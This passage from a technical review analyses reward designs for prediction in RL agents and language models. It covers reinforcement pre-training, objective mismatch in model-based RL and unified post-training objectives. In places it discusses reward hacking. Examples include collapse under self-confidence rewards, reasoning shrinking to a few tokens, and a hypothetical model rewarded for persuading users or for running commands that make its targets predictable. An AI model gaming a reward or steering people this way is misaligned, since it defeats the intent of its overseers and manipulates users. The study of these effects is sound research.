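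That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Lu and colleagues found that on WebShop, shuffled observations gave almost none of the improvement that correct ones gave. Their model learned to predict the text of whole pages, while Wang's learned to predict only a few fields. Whole pages offer more to learn, so correct content could matter more when predicting them. Wang's WebShop results are inconclusive, because the loss with correct predictions gave 63.0% with one seed and 46.0% with another, against 60.0% for ordinary GRPO.

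At 8B, using the prediction signal as a loss became risky. One of the three runs with correct targets reached 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, but the other two ended at zero. One of those had reached 71.9% before it collapsed. In the other, the agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36, and every attempt in every group failed.

With the weight halved, the 8B model did not fail on a seed that had failed before, and it ended at 65.1%. A run with shuffled targets also avoided failure, at 79.3%. But if each run had a two-in-three chance of failing, there would still be an 11% chance that neither would fail, so it is too early to say that correct targets are riskier than shuffled ones.

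The prediction signal was only a loss, so these failures did not come from a reward for predictable actions. They could come from the same drift that may explain ECHO's collapse at a large λ, since correct targets become easy to predict once an agent settles into a routine. Shuffled targets stay hard to predict while the agent's situations vary, so the loss would keep disturbing the routine. Wang's runs did not test this explanation.

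### Wrong observations and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues applied similar controls to RWML in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 recorded ALFWorld steps. One version rewarded the model for predicting the true next observation, and another for matching an observation taken from a different step. A third gave a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. GRPO divided by the standard deviation in all three.

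The table shows how often the trained models completed household tasks in a single attempt, how many tasks they solved at least once in 64 attempts, and how often they predicted the next observation correctly. The agent chose from a list of permitted actions in the first two columns, but had to write its actions without a list in the last.

| Reward during training | One attempt | 64 attempts | Correct predictions | One attempt, no list |
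|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 0.02% |
| True observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 14.3% |

Better prediction did not reliably improve the models' actions. The single-attempt gain from the coin flip was almost three quarters of the gain from true observations. Mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but lowered its task success by only 2.7 percentage points. Without a list of actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three.

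When the reward is a coin flip, the advantage does not depend on the answer, so the average policy gradient is zero. Individual updates can still change the model by chance, and the objective contains other terms, including a small entropy term that normally encourages varied output.

Variety could have helped here, because the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions. After the coin-flip training, this fell to 1.9%, and the share of steps without a working action fell from 63.3% to 19.5%. Che and colleagues did not report a run with the entropy term but no reward, which would show whether that term was responsible.

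In a control by Yu and colleagues that seems to contradict the result, rewarding the model only for using the correct format raised its success on ALFWorld only from 13.0% to 15.1%. With this reward, the policy gradient vanishes once every answer in a group is well formed, because all the rewards are then equal. Rewards assigned by coin flip keep changing the model, since all eight in a group match only once in 128 groups on average. The two studies also used different training data, so the difference between the controls could have several causes.

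Che and colleagues tested the value of the true observations in another way by shuffling the rewards among the eight answers to each example, so that an answer no longer necessarily received the reward it had earned. Single-attempt success fell from 37.3% to 28.4%. Matching rewards to accurate answers therefore seems to have helped, although they report only one training run for each condition.

They also tested the signal as a loss, training the model to match the token probabilities of a second copy that was given the next observation. Success reached 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones, so, as with the rewards, much of the gain did not require correct information. In another text environment, ScienceWorld, single-attempt success stayed below 2% under every condition, so those results give little evidence about which reward is best.

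### Does the channel decide?

Wang argues that "the channel, not the content, decides what works", where the channel is whether the signal enters training as a reward or as a loss. The 4B runs support this: the same prediction signal led to collapse as a reward under standard GRPO and to better results as a loss. But the reward became harmless without the division, and the loss sometimes failed at 8B.

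Wang built a synthetic environment in which agents had to discover hidden rules about rooms and devices. There, a prediction reward even did better than a loss. The best run with the reward succeeded in 34.3% of test games, compared with 17.1% for a loss on the same features and 10.7% for ordinary GRPO. However, the difference may not come only from using a reward instead of a loss, because only the agent with the prediction reward trained without the division.

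RWML is harder to reconcile with Wang's claim. It uses a reward and standard GRPO, but it improved the model in both studies. The effect may depend on whether the prediction reward reaches the tokens that choose the action. The table compares this with the results on ALFWorld. The success rates are comparable only within each row, because the models and training differ between rows.

| Method | Can actions earn the prediction reward? | Divides by group spread? | Success with the method | Success without it |
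|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, standard reward | Yes | Yes | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| Wang, without division | Yes | No | 52.9% | 57.9% |
| Role-Agent | Only if the task succeeds | Yes | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| RWML | No | Yes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Che and colleagues, true observations | No | Yes | 37.3% | 11.5% |

This explanation fits all five rows. The only method that collapsed rewarded actions for predictability even when the task failed, and amplified that reward. In RWML, the actions are already in the prompt, so training can improve the predictions but can't reinforce actions for having predictable results.

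RWML differs from Wang's method in three other ways. It scores each prediction as right or wrong, while Wang's method rewards changes in accuracy. It compares answers to the same example, while Wang's software compares steps from different parts of an episode. It uses no task reward during the prediction stage, so a drop in task success cannot increase the influence of the prediction reward. Any of these differences could have prevented the collapse.

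A reward can also reach the action tokens without causing a collapse. Wang tested a reward for accurate recall, which used the same division. The agent succeeded in 44.3% of the 140 games, almost exactly the 44.1% average of ordinary GRPO. The random reward also reached the action tokens, and it lowered success, but not to zero. Collapse appears to depend on whether the agent's actions can raise the reward and whether the agent can raise it by following a predictable routine that doesn't complete the task.

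A direct test, which none of the 74 runs performed, would keep Wang's setup but apply the prediction reward only to the tokens that state the prediction, and only the task reward to the tokens for the action and the reasoning behind it. If the agent then kept succeeding under standard GRPO, rewarding predictable actions probably caused the original collapse. If it still failed, changes to the shared weights would be the more likely cause.

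With so few seeds, the five-point gap between the two runs without division could be due to chance, since healthy 4B runs that differed only in their seed varied by up to 17 percentage points. Chance can't explain the collapse, because it happened in 11 runs across three model sizes and several weights and group sizes.

The models' limited ability also matters. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts would fail all four attempts in only one group out of 10,000, so the failure Wang found on ALFWorld might never begin. Stronger models could still fail this way on tasks they rarely solve. The 8B loss runs collapsed, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer, but the studies didn't test any model larger than 8B.

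ALFWorld and WebShop also make it unusually easy for an agent to stay in predictable states, because neither environment changes until the agent acts and both respond with text that follows fixed patterns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites models that predict the next state in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. A prediction reward might be less harmful in an environment that disrupts an idle agent, as Tetris does, but these experiments did not include such an environment.

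## Rewarding a language model for predicting text

RWML rewarded a model for predicting observations that were already recorded. Ordinary text supplies far more material of this kind, since each word in a document is the correct prediction from the words before it. Language models first learn to predict text during pre-training, using a cross-entropy loss. In 2025, several groups began to treat the prediction as an action and reward the model for getting it right.

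### Cross-entropy as a policy gradient

Suppose a text continues with a certain token, to which the model gives probability p. Cross-entropy training moves the weights along ∇log p. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrite this gradient as an average over the tokens that the model might sample. Let the reward r(a) be 1/p for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The wrong tokens then drop out of the policy gradient, which leaves

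sum of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a) = p × (1/p) × ∇log p = ∇log p

Cross-entropy training therefore follows the policy gradient of a model that samples one token and receives a reward of 1/p if that token is correct, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. The wrong tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

With a plain reward of 1 for the correct token, the average update is p × ∇log p. This points in the same direction as the cross-entropy update but is p times as large, or a hundredth of the size at p = 0.01. It is also noisier, because a model that samples eight tokens at p = 0.01 has an 8% chance of including the correct one, whereas cross-entropy uses the correct token every time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes up part of the difference in size. In large groups, it changes the factor from p to about √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.1 at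 p = 0.01. Without the division, the plain reward gives the same average update as the loss of 1 − p that did better than cross-entropy in the simulated shop.

The identity holds between gradients, and 1/p must be treated as a constant multiplier. A model that receives a reward of 1/p with probability p has an average reward of 1 for any p, so changing p cannot increase the average.

The plain reward also has a different optimum from cross-entropy when the same context has several possible continuations. Suppose writers follow a phrase with "north" 60% of the time and "south" 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "north" a probability of 0.6. If the model guesses "north" with probability q and "south" otherwise, its average plain reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The concert forecast moved to 1 because it influenced the outcome. The language model has no such influence,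 and it moves to 1 because always guessing the more likely word earns the most reward. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a sign that a model is steering the outcome.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference on mathematics problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward was either 1 for a correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, or the logarithm of that probability. When the model always chose its most probable token, the success rates were close, at 42.7%, 44.2% and 43.3% in that order. But the perplexity of the correct answers, which has a minimum of 1 and rises as the model gives them less probability, was 13.9, 7.1 and 2.2. Only the logarithmic reward strongly discouraged the model from giving almost no probability to answers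 it rated unlikely.

Wu and colleagues used the identity to design new losses. They replaced the reward of 1/p with

(1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

which is ordinary cross-entropy when β is 0. At p = 0.5 the ordinary reward is 2, while a β of −0.25 raises it to 2.28 and a β of 0.5 lowers it to 1.63. Other versions gave small rewards or penalties to wrong tokens. The researchers trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and put the larger ones through a further 100 billion tokens and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. Perplexity ended up about the same in every version. The negative β concentrated the models' predictions on fewer tokens, and reinforcement learning then worked better, although one might have expected a wider spread to help exploration.

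### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. RPT adds reasoning before the prediction. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought (reasoning spelled out in words), and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight attempts at each position.

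Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They used a smaller model's uncertainty to find the tokens that were hard to predict, and concentrated training on those. After training, the model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly on the easiest of three test sets and 23.8% on the hardest. Before training, it scored 41.6% and 20.4% when it predicted directly, but only 3.3% and 1.4% when it reasoned first. Training thus mostly made the model's reasoning usable for an unfamiliar task, and the gain over predicting without reasoning was 3 to 4 percentage points. A single prediction could take about 8,000 tokens of output.

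Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, also rose after the training, from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, the RPT model reached 58.3% and the original model 52.7%, though with 200 test questions part of that gap could be chance. A third model, which had continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, reached only 13.0%. It is a weak baseline because training a reasoning model on text without reasoning had already cut its score from 51.2% to 10.7%.

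### RLP: rewarding the gain from a thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper from NVIDIA that autumn, scored the thought instead of the guess. Their reward is

log p(next token | context, thought) − log p̄(next token | context)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that does not see the thought. A thought that lifts the probability of the true next token from 0.2 to 0.4 earns log 0.4 − log 0.2 = 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69.

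This reward discourages unfounded confidence. Suppose the next token is the result of a fair coin flip, and a thought raises the probability of a randomly chosen side from 0.5 to 0.9. The reward is 0.59 if that side comes up and −1.61 if it does not, for an average of −0.51. Averaged over the possible continuations, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces cross-entropy.

RLP samples several thoughts at each position, usually 16, and subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It then updates only the probabilities of the thought tokens. All the thoughts in a group share the same baseline from the slow copy, so subtracting the average removes it. For example, two thoughts that give the true token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 differ in reward by 1.39 whatever the copy predicts. The baseline shows whether thinking helped, but it has no effect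 on what the model learns in the published update. This conflicts with Hatamizadeh and colleagues' argument that the slow copy discourages reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what it is supposed to measure.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general text, applying the reward at one random position per document. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests before and after each model received the same further training with demonstrations and task rewards.

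| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Further next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP improved a 12-billion-parameter model more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. After the later training, however, its lead over the same model without RLP shrank to 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%), so ordinary methods could provide most of the gain from RLP.

Sampling thoughts takes so much computation that training with RLP on 170 million tokens used as much as next-token training on 6 billion. At equal computation, RLP still scored 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for next-token training. It also scored higher than RPT (42.9% compared with 35.7%), but that test started from a small base model, and RPT was designed for a model that could already reason.

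The tests favour models that write out their reasoning, and RLP gives a model practice at this while next-token training does not. Some of the gain could therefore come from the practice rather than from learning which thoughts help the model predict text. A run with random rewards, like the coin-flip control for RWML, would help separate these effects.

### Longer targets and ordinary text

A model can learn only so much from rewards for predicting one token at a time, since many tokens depend on wording more than on content. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had models reason and then predict a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A second language model gave a reward of 1 if the prediction had the same meaning as the original. At first this grader compared each prediction with a single sentence, so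 it rejected correct predictions that continued into the following sentences. Comparing predictions with a longer passage, and accepting any that matched its opening, made training steadier and improved mathematics results. Training on this task raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, already trained to follow instructions, from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The training data included selected mathematics questions and answers, so the gains do not come from raw text alone.

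In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded predictions made without a reasoning step. Their models compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, and next-token training never tests that memory over several of the model's own predictions in a row. The researchers therefore rewarded continuations of several tokens according to how closely the network's internal features for the predicted tokens resembled those for the true ones, while also training with a cross-entropy loss. On one set of questions about long documents, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 9.0%, compared with 7.2% after cross-entropy training alone.

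The largest of these follow-ups, *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 3 to 30 billion parameters to reason about hidden words in Wikipedia text and recover them. RPT's method of selecting uncertain tokens failed on this text because many of those tokens were unpredictable, and training stalled once every attempt in a group earned the same reward. Hiding random words worked better, and letting the model choose which words to hide worked better still. The 30-billion-parameter model's average test score rose from 38.9% before training to 40.4% with random words and 43.6% with chosen ones. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on chosen words scored 7.3 points higher than the base model. This lead fell to 2.6 points after both models had further training on questions with checked answers.

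Gains can also be very small. In *LoopRPT*, a 2026 paper on a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, reinforcement pre-training raised accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 73.85% to 73.91%.

### What a fixed corpus rules out

In all these methods, the target text existed before the model produced its output, so, as with RWML's recorded observations, the model could not have influenced it, and training has no such influence to credit. The choice between a loss and a reward affects how confident the model becomes and how noisy its learning is, but neither trains the model to change the text. The identity between cross-entropy and the policy gradient also depends on the target text being fixed. If the sampled token changed the text that followed, a policy gradient on later rewards would credit the token for that change, but cross-entropy would not.

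Xing and colleagues' method already loosens the condition, because the model chooses its own targets. If the chooser were rewarded for accurate predictions, it would hide the easiest words, much as an agent retreats to a dark room. They instead reward it with the share of the predictor's eight attempts that fail, or with nothing if all eight fail. This reward is closer to curiosity, but it does not fully exclude noise. The chooser earns 0.47 on average for hiding a random digit that the predictor guesses correctly a tenth of the time, almost as much as the 0.50 it earns for a word that the predictor gets right half the time.

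The condition fails completely when the model writes the target itself. Suppose it writes "north" with probability 0.6 and "south" with probability 0.4, and earns the log-probability of whichever word it wrote. The rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, the same as for the white and grey rooms under surprise minimisation, and the policy gradient makes "north" more likely until the model writes nothing else. Cross-entropy on the same text doesn't favour either word, because the model's samples already follow its own probabilities. The learning term averages zero, and the weights change only through chance variation in the samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that rewards based on a model's own confidence tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of variety. Xing and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement with the majority of a model's own answers leads to collapse in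 long training runs.

A released model can influence the text it is later trained on. Imagine an email program that suggests a closing phrase. Without a suggestion, 40% of users write "Best wishes" and 30% write "Thanks". Suggesting "Best wishes" persuades 10% of the users who would have written something else, so 46% end up writing it. Suggesting "Thanks" persuades 30% of those who would not have written "Thanks", so 51% end up writing it. A model fitted to old emails suggests "Best wishes", and refitting it to new emails does not change this, because the suggestion has made that phrase more common. A model rewarded whenever the user's email matches its suggestion learns to suggest "Thanks", because it is also rewarded for the users it persuades.

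If a grader accepts approximate matches, the model can raise its reward without predicting better, even though it cannot change the text. Under Li and colleagues' relaxed rule, a short, vague sentence earns as much as a detailed one when it passes. If the vague sentence passes 50% of the time and the detailed one 20%, training favours the vague one. Hwang and colleagues compute their score from the network's own features, so a token whose features resemble those of many others could score well without being right, though the cross-entropy loss discourages this. Neither group reported these problems, but both are risks. Exact matching avoids them but also rejects correct paraphrases.

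### Choosing thoughts for their effect

Even with a fixed text and an exact grader, rewarding reasoning changes what the model learns to do. A thought can't alter the text, but it alters the context from which the model predicts. For a thought z and a logarithmic reward, Kwiatkowski and colleagues divide the gradient into two terms, averaged over sampled thoughts:

log p(answer | z) × ∇log π(z) + ∇log p(answer | z)

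The first term is a policy gradient, which makes a thought more likely if a good prediction tends to follow it. It has the form of a steering term, except that it changes the model's own thoughts rather than the data. The second is a learning term, which improves the prediction that follows a given thought. RLP uses only the first term.

Such training appears to select thoughts directly for their effect on the score. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the logarithmic reward on long mathematical proofs, the Llama model's chains of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. The model had almost stopped reasoning, and its perplexity of 3.04 matched that of a model trained to predict the proofs without chains of thought. Before training, longer thoughts had tended to come with lower probabilities for the correct answer, so dropping them raised the reward. On short answers,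 the thoughts shortened at first and then grew longer again.

Penalising short thoughts kept the model reasoning but made its predictions worse. In another run, the researchers first taught the model to predict answers that came after a chain of thought. The length then stayed stable, which fits the idea that the original thoughts had been interfering with its predictions. However, the predictions were no better than without reasoning. A reward that used the probability itself left the chains at about 470 tokens because the model learned almost nothing from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes the same problem with long answers, whose exact probabilities can be close to zero. Even if a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

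None of these rewards depends directly on whether a thought is true or explains how the model reached its prediction. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier method in which models were rewarded for helpful thoughts and learned to repeat the target token in them. When the text is fixed, a step can increase the reward only by improving the prediction or its grade. If the model could also send a message or run a command before someone wrote the target, the same policy gradient would reinforce those actions for making the target easier to predict.

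## Single objectives for prediction and control

The methods described so far keep prediction and task reward separate, even when one network learns from both. Some agents also plan with their learned predictor, or world model, by trying out actions in it before taking them. A model that predicts well can still lead to poor actions, so several groups have looked for a single objective to train prediction and action together.

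### Accurate models and poor actions

Suppose a model of a maze predicts 99% of moves correctly but wrongly shows a gap in one wall. If the gap looks like a shortcut to the goal, the planner sends the agent into the wall. Training for likelihood gives this error the same weight as any other. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch, since developers train the model to make recorded transitions probable but then use it to earn reward.

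Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they measured likelihood on expert performances, models with higher likelihood tended to produce more reward, though with wide scatter. On data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear trend. They also trained models of the cart on such data and retested the controller after each pass through it. Reward peaked and then declined while the likelihood of held-out data was still slowly improving.

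In another test, they searched for changes to a trained model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower reward without lowering likelihood. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. This shows that a model with a high likelihood can still be bad, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, and the cart's controller then needed less data. But this method requires an expert's path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

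### One bound for model and policy

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the true average return. This bound belongs to the same mathematical family as the free energy in active inference.

Take a gamble that pays 4 or 1 with equal probability, so the average payoff is 2.5. Let p be the true probability of an outcome, q the model's probability and R the payoff. The average payoff is the sum of p × R, which equals the sum of q × (p/q) × R. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

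log(average payoff) ≥ average over q of [ log R + log(p/q) ]

The right-hand side averages over outcomes drawn from the model, so an agent can estimate it by simulation. The term log R favours high payoffs, while log(p/q) penalises the model for making an outcome more likely than it really is. The table shows the bound for three models, converted back from logarithms.

| Model's probability of the higher payoff | Average payoff in the model | Lower bound on the true average |
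|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (accurate) | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 3.85 | 2.28 |

The model that gives the best bound multiplies each true probability by its payoff and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. This model is inaccurate and overstates the average payoff, but the penalty cancels the overstatement, so the bound equals the true average.

For longer tasks with positive rewards, the bound is the discounted sum of an adjusted reward over simulated transitions. Apart from a constant, the adjusted reward is

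(1 − γ) × log r + log p(s′ | s, a) − log q(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor.

The agent doesn't know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real next states from modelled ones, given the state and action. An ideal classifier gives a next state the probability C = p/(p + q) of being real, so C/(1 − C) equals p/q. In the gamble, if the model gives the higher payoff a probability of 0.8, then C for that payoff is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, and log(p/q) is −0.47. With an imperfect classifier, the result may no longer be a lower bound.

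Training alternates between the parts. The policy learns from simulated transitions scored by the adjusted reward. The model learns to produce next states that the classifier labels as real and that have high value.

### What the bound credits

Eysenbach and colleagues state that the best model makes each trajectory more likely in proportion to its return. Their proof covers a tighter version of the bound, for which they had no working algorithm. The simpler bound also produces an optimistic model, because its best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of γ times that state's value, then normalizes. If actions have only one possible result, this reweighting changes nothing and the best model is accurate.

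In a 10-by-10 grid, random disturbances pushed the agent in all directions equally, but the learned model predicted that they would push it towards the goal. The agent learned faster than one that used Q-learning with the correct model. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the learned model's optimism, which made a rare reward easier to find.

The policy receives more reward where the model is accurate. The average of log(p/q) over outcomes sampled from the model is zero if the model is accurate and negative otherwise. Surprise minimisation, by contrast, penalises randomness itself. Under the bound, a fair coin incurs no penalty if the model gives heads a probability of 50%. If the model gives 80%, the average penalty is 0.19 per flip, which encourages the policy to avoid the coin.

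Avoiding the model's errors can help an agent. In a grid with obstacles, Eysenbach and colleagues restricted one model to a single prediction for each 3-by-3 block of squares, which blurred the obstacles. The agent kept away from the obstacles and reached the goal when its reward included the classifier term, but without that term it tried to go through a wall and failed.

But the term also discourages the agent from visiting places the model hasn't learned yet, whereas a curiosity reward encourages such visits. The term hurt performance in larger robot simulations, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new objective for the model. This version roughly matched MBPO, a leading method with a likelihood-trained model, on three movement tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. These results support the new model objective, but they don't test the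 full bound.

The model could still be unrealistic. In one task, it predicted that a puck would move towards a robot arm before the arm had touched it. The simulation was deterministic, so an ideal model would have been accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues attributed the error to the network's limited capacity, which made predictable events look random and so allowed optimistic predictions.

### Adding the representation

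Many agents, like the curious ones with ICM, first reduce raw observations to features. Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, bring this step into the bound. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), has an encoder that turns a state s into features z, a model that predicts the next features z′, and a policy that acts on the features. The adjusted reward is

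(1 − γ) × log r + log e(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a)

where e is the encoder's probability for the features and m is the model's. The mismatch between e and m can shrink in three ways: the model can predict better, the encoder can produce features that are easier to predict, or the policy can go where the two already agree. Giving every state the same features would make prediction trivial, but it would also lower the policy's reward. As in the earlier bound, the best model in theory is tilted towards high returns.

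In their implementation, Ghugare and colleagues dropped the logarithm from the reward and gave the policy's accuracy term a weight of 0.1, so the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The policy still earns reward for staying where the model is accurate, unlike in the larger experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues.

After 200,000 steps, ALM had the highest score on four of five simulated movement tasks. It averaged 5,306 on a simplified humanoid, compared with 1,470 for the next best method, and 10,789 on the running robot, compared with 9,220. It needed about as little data as methods that train several networks side by side, and took roughly a sixth of the time. Most of the comparison scores came from earlier papers, and the closest competing method also had a different architecture, so the shared objective may not explain the whole gap.

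When Ghugare and colleagues removed parts of ALM's objective, they found that the term matching predicted features to encoded ones was crucial. Without it, predictions diverged after two steps, whereas the full method's predictions stayed accurate for about 20. The value term should make the model optimistic, but removing it had little effect. The accuracy term in the policy's reward made learning more stable on some tasks. Much of ALM's success may therefore come from learning predictable features, which an auxiliary loss can also provide.

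Mismatch between the objectives for prediction and control is a real problem, but separate objectives can still work well, so a single objective isn't necessary. Ghugare and colleagues list an early version of the agent Dreamer among methods that fit a model to observations independently of the reward. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dreamer's third generation outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with one configuration.

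### Predicting only what affects value

Another response to mismatch is to stop asking the model for a full description of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, which planners use to estimate value. For a policy π and a value function v, it replaces the value of a state with

average of [ r + γ × v(s′) ]

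over the policy's actions and their results. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same update in every case. The training loss adds up the differences between the updates computed from real transitions and those computed from the model.

In the gamble, a model that predicts a certain payoff of 2.5 is value equivalent to the truth if only the average payoff matters, even though 2.5 never occurs. The optimistic model is not value equivalent, because its average is 3.4. A value function that counted only payoffs above 3 would rule out the first model too, because that model never predicts such a payoff and one occurs half the time. Each independent value function rules out some of the remaining wrong models, until only the true model is left, given enough value functions and policies.

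Grimm and colleagues proved that likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one, because it uses limited capacity on details that don't affect value. They tested this in a four-room maze, a catching game and the cart-and-pole task, with models trained on data from random actions. Planning generally gave better results with value-trained models than with likelihood-trained ones, especially when the models had little capacity.

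"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" interprets MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an application of the principle. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and move probabilities, without having to predict the next screen. Such a model can ignore a television showing static if the picture doesn't affect the score. Value equivalence changes which errors count in the model's loss, but the model still learns from recorded transitions, and the policy isn't rewarded for making the model accurate.

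Eysenbach and colleagues compared their model objective with an earlier value-based loss and with a weighted likelihood. Both alternatives did poorly, but the comparison used only one manipulation task, which isn't enough to rank the approaches.

### Learning what to predict

In value equivalence, a person still chooses value as the thing to predict. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel, et al., 2020) leaves that choice to training. Each agent outputs a policy and a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A separate network, the learning rule, supplies targets for both, and the agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to them. An outer loop then adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

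The discovered rule includes its own alternative to value functions. Although Oh and colleagues discovered it on toy problems, it also trained agents to play Atari games with some success. DeepMind's later version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), DiscoRL can match or surpass hand-designed policy-gradient objectives on several sets of games. The search requires a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts it at about 34 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games for one version of the rule.

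In this method, an agent's predictions are trained only to match their targets. The outer loop credits the targets for all the reward that results from using them, including reward from changes in how the agent acts, but not for prediction accuracy. A rule that led agents into predictable places would therefore be kept only if they earned high reward there.

### One objective for language models

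Developers usually train a language model on example answers first (supervised fine-tuning) and then with reinforcement learning. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write both as parts of a common objective:

J = average reward − μ × KL(demonstrations ‖ model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the people or systems that wrote the demonstrations. Apart from a constant, it equals the cross-entropy on the demonstrations. The gradient is therefore

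mean over the model's answers of [ r × ∇log π ] + μ × mean over the demonstrations of [ ∇log π ]

which is a policy gradient plus a supervised update. Lv and colleagues rewrite both terms in one form, building on the kind of identity that turns cross-entropy into a policy gradient. In this form, every method multiplies ∇π by an advantage, divides it by a reference probability, and may switch it off for stability. Supervised fine-tuning uses an advantage of 1 and the model's current probability as the reference.

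Any two goals can be added together, whether or not they agree, so a combined objective does not by itself support Lv and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of training have no intrinsic conflict. Suppose the demonstrations always give answer A, while only answer B earns a reward of 1. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes P(B) + μ × log P(A), which is highest when P(A) = μ. The developer therefore determines the balance between the two answers by setting μ. With μ at 0.2, the model gives the rewarded answer 80% of the time.

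Their practical method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), uses only one of the two losses on each question. The model attempts each question eight times. With the Qwen models, HPT trains on the demonstration if all eight attempts fail, since GRPO would then have no gradient, and uses reinforcement learning otherwise. With Llama, it trains on the demonstration if two or fewer attempts succeed. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

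| Starting model | Demonstrations only | GRPO only | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.9% | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.5% | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

The usual order, training the 7B model on demonstrations and then with GRPO, gave 46.5%, more than 6 points below HPT. On a set of 500 problems, HPT solved 58 that the GRPO-only model missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO-only model solved. These results show the benefit of choosing the right signal for each question, and that benefit doesn't depend on the common formula.

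Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and use one loss from the first day of training to the last:

loss = −average of log π(answer | prompt)

The same cross-entropy objective can train a model on ordinary text, demonstrations or its own successful answers, in any mixture. MaxRL, which raises the logarithm of the probability of success, links this objective to reinforcement learning. Its gradient is the average of ∇log π over successful answers. If two of eight attempts succeed, the success rate is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and each failure a weight of 0. Averaged over all eight attempts, these weights give the same update as fitting the two successes with cross-entropy.

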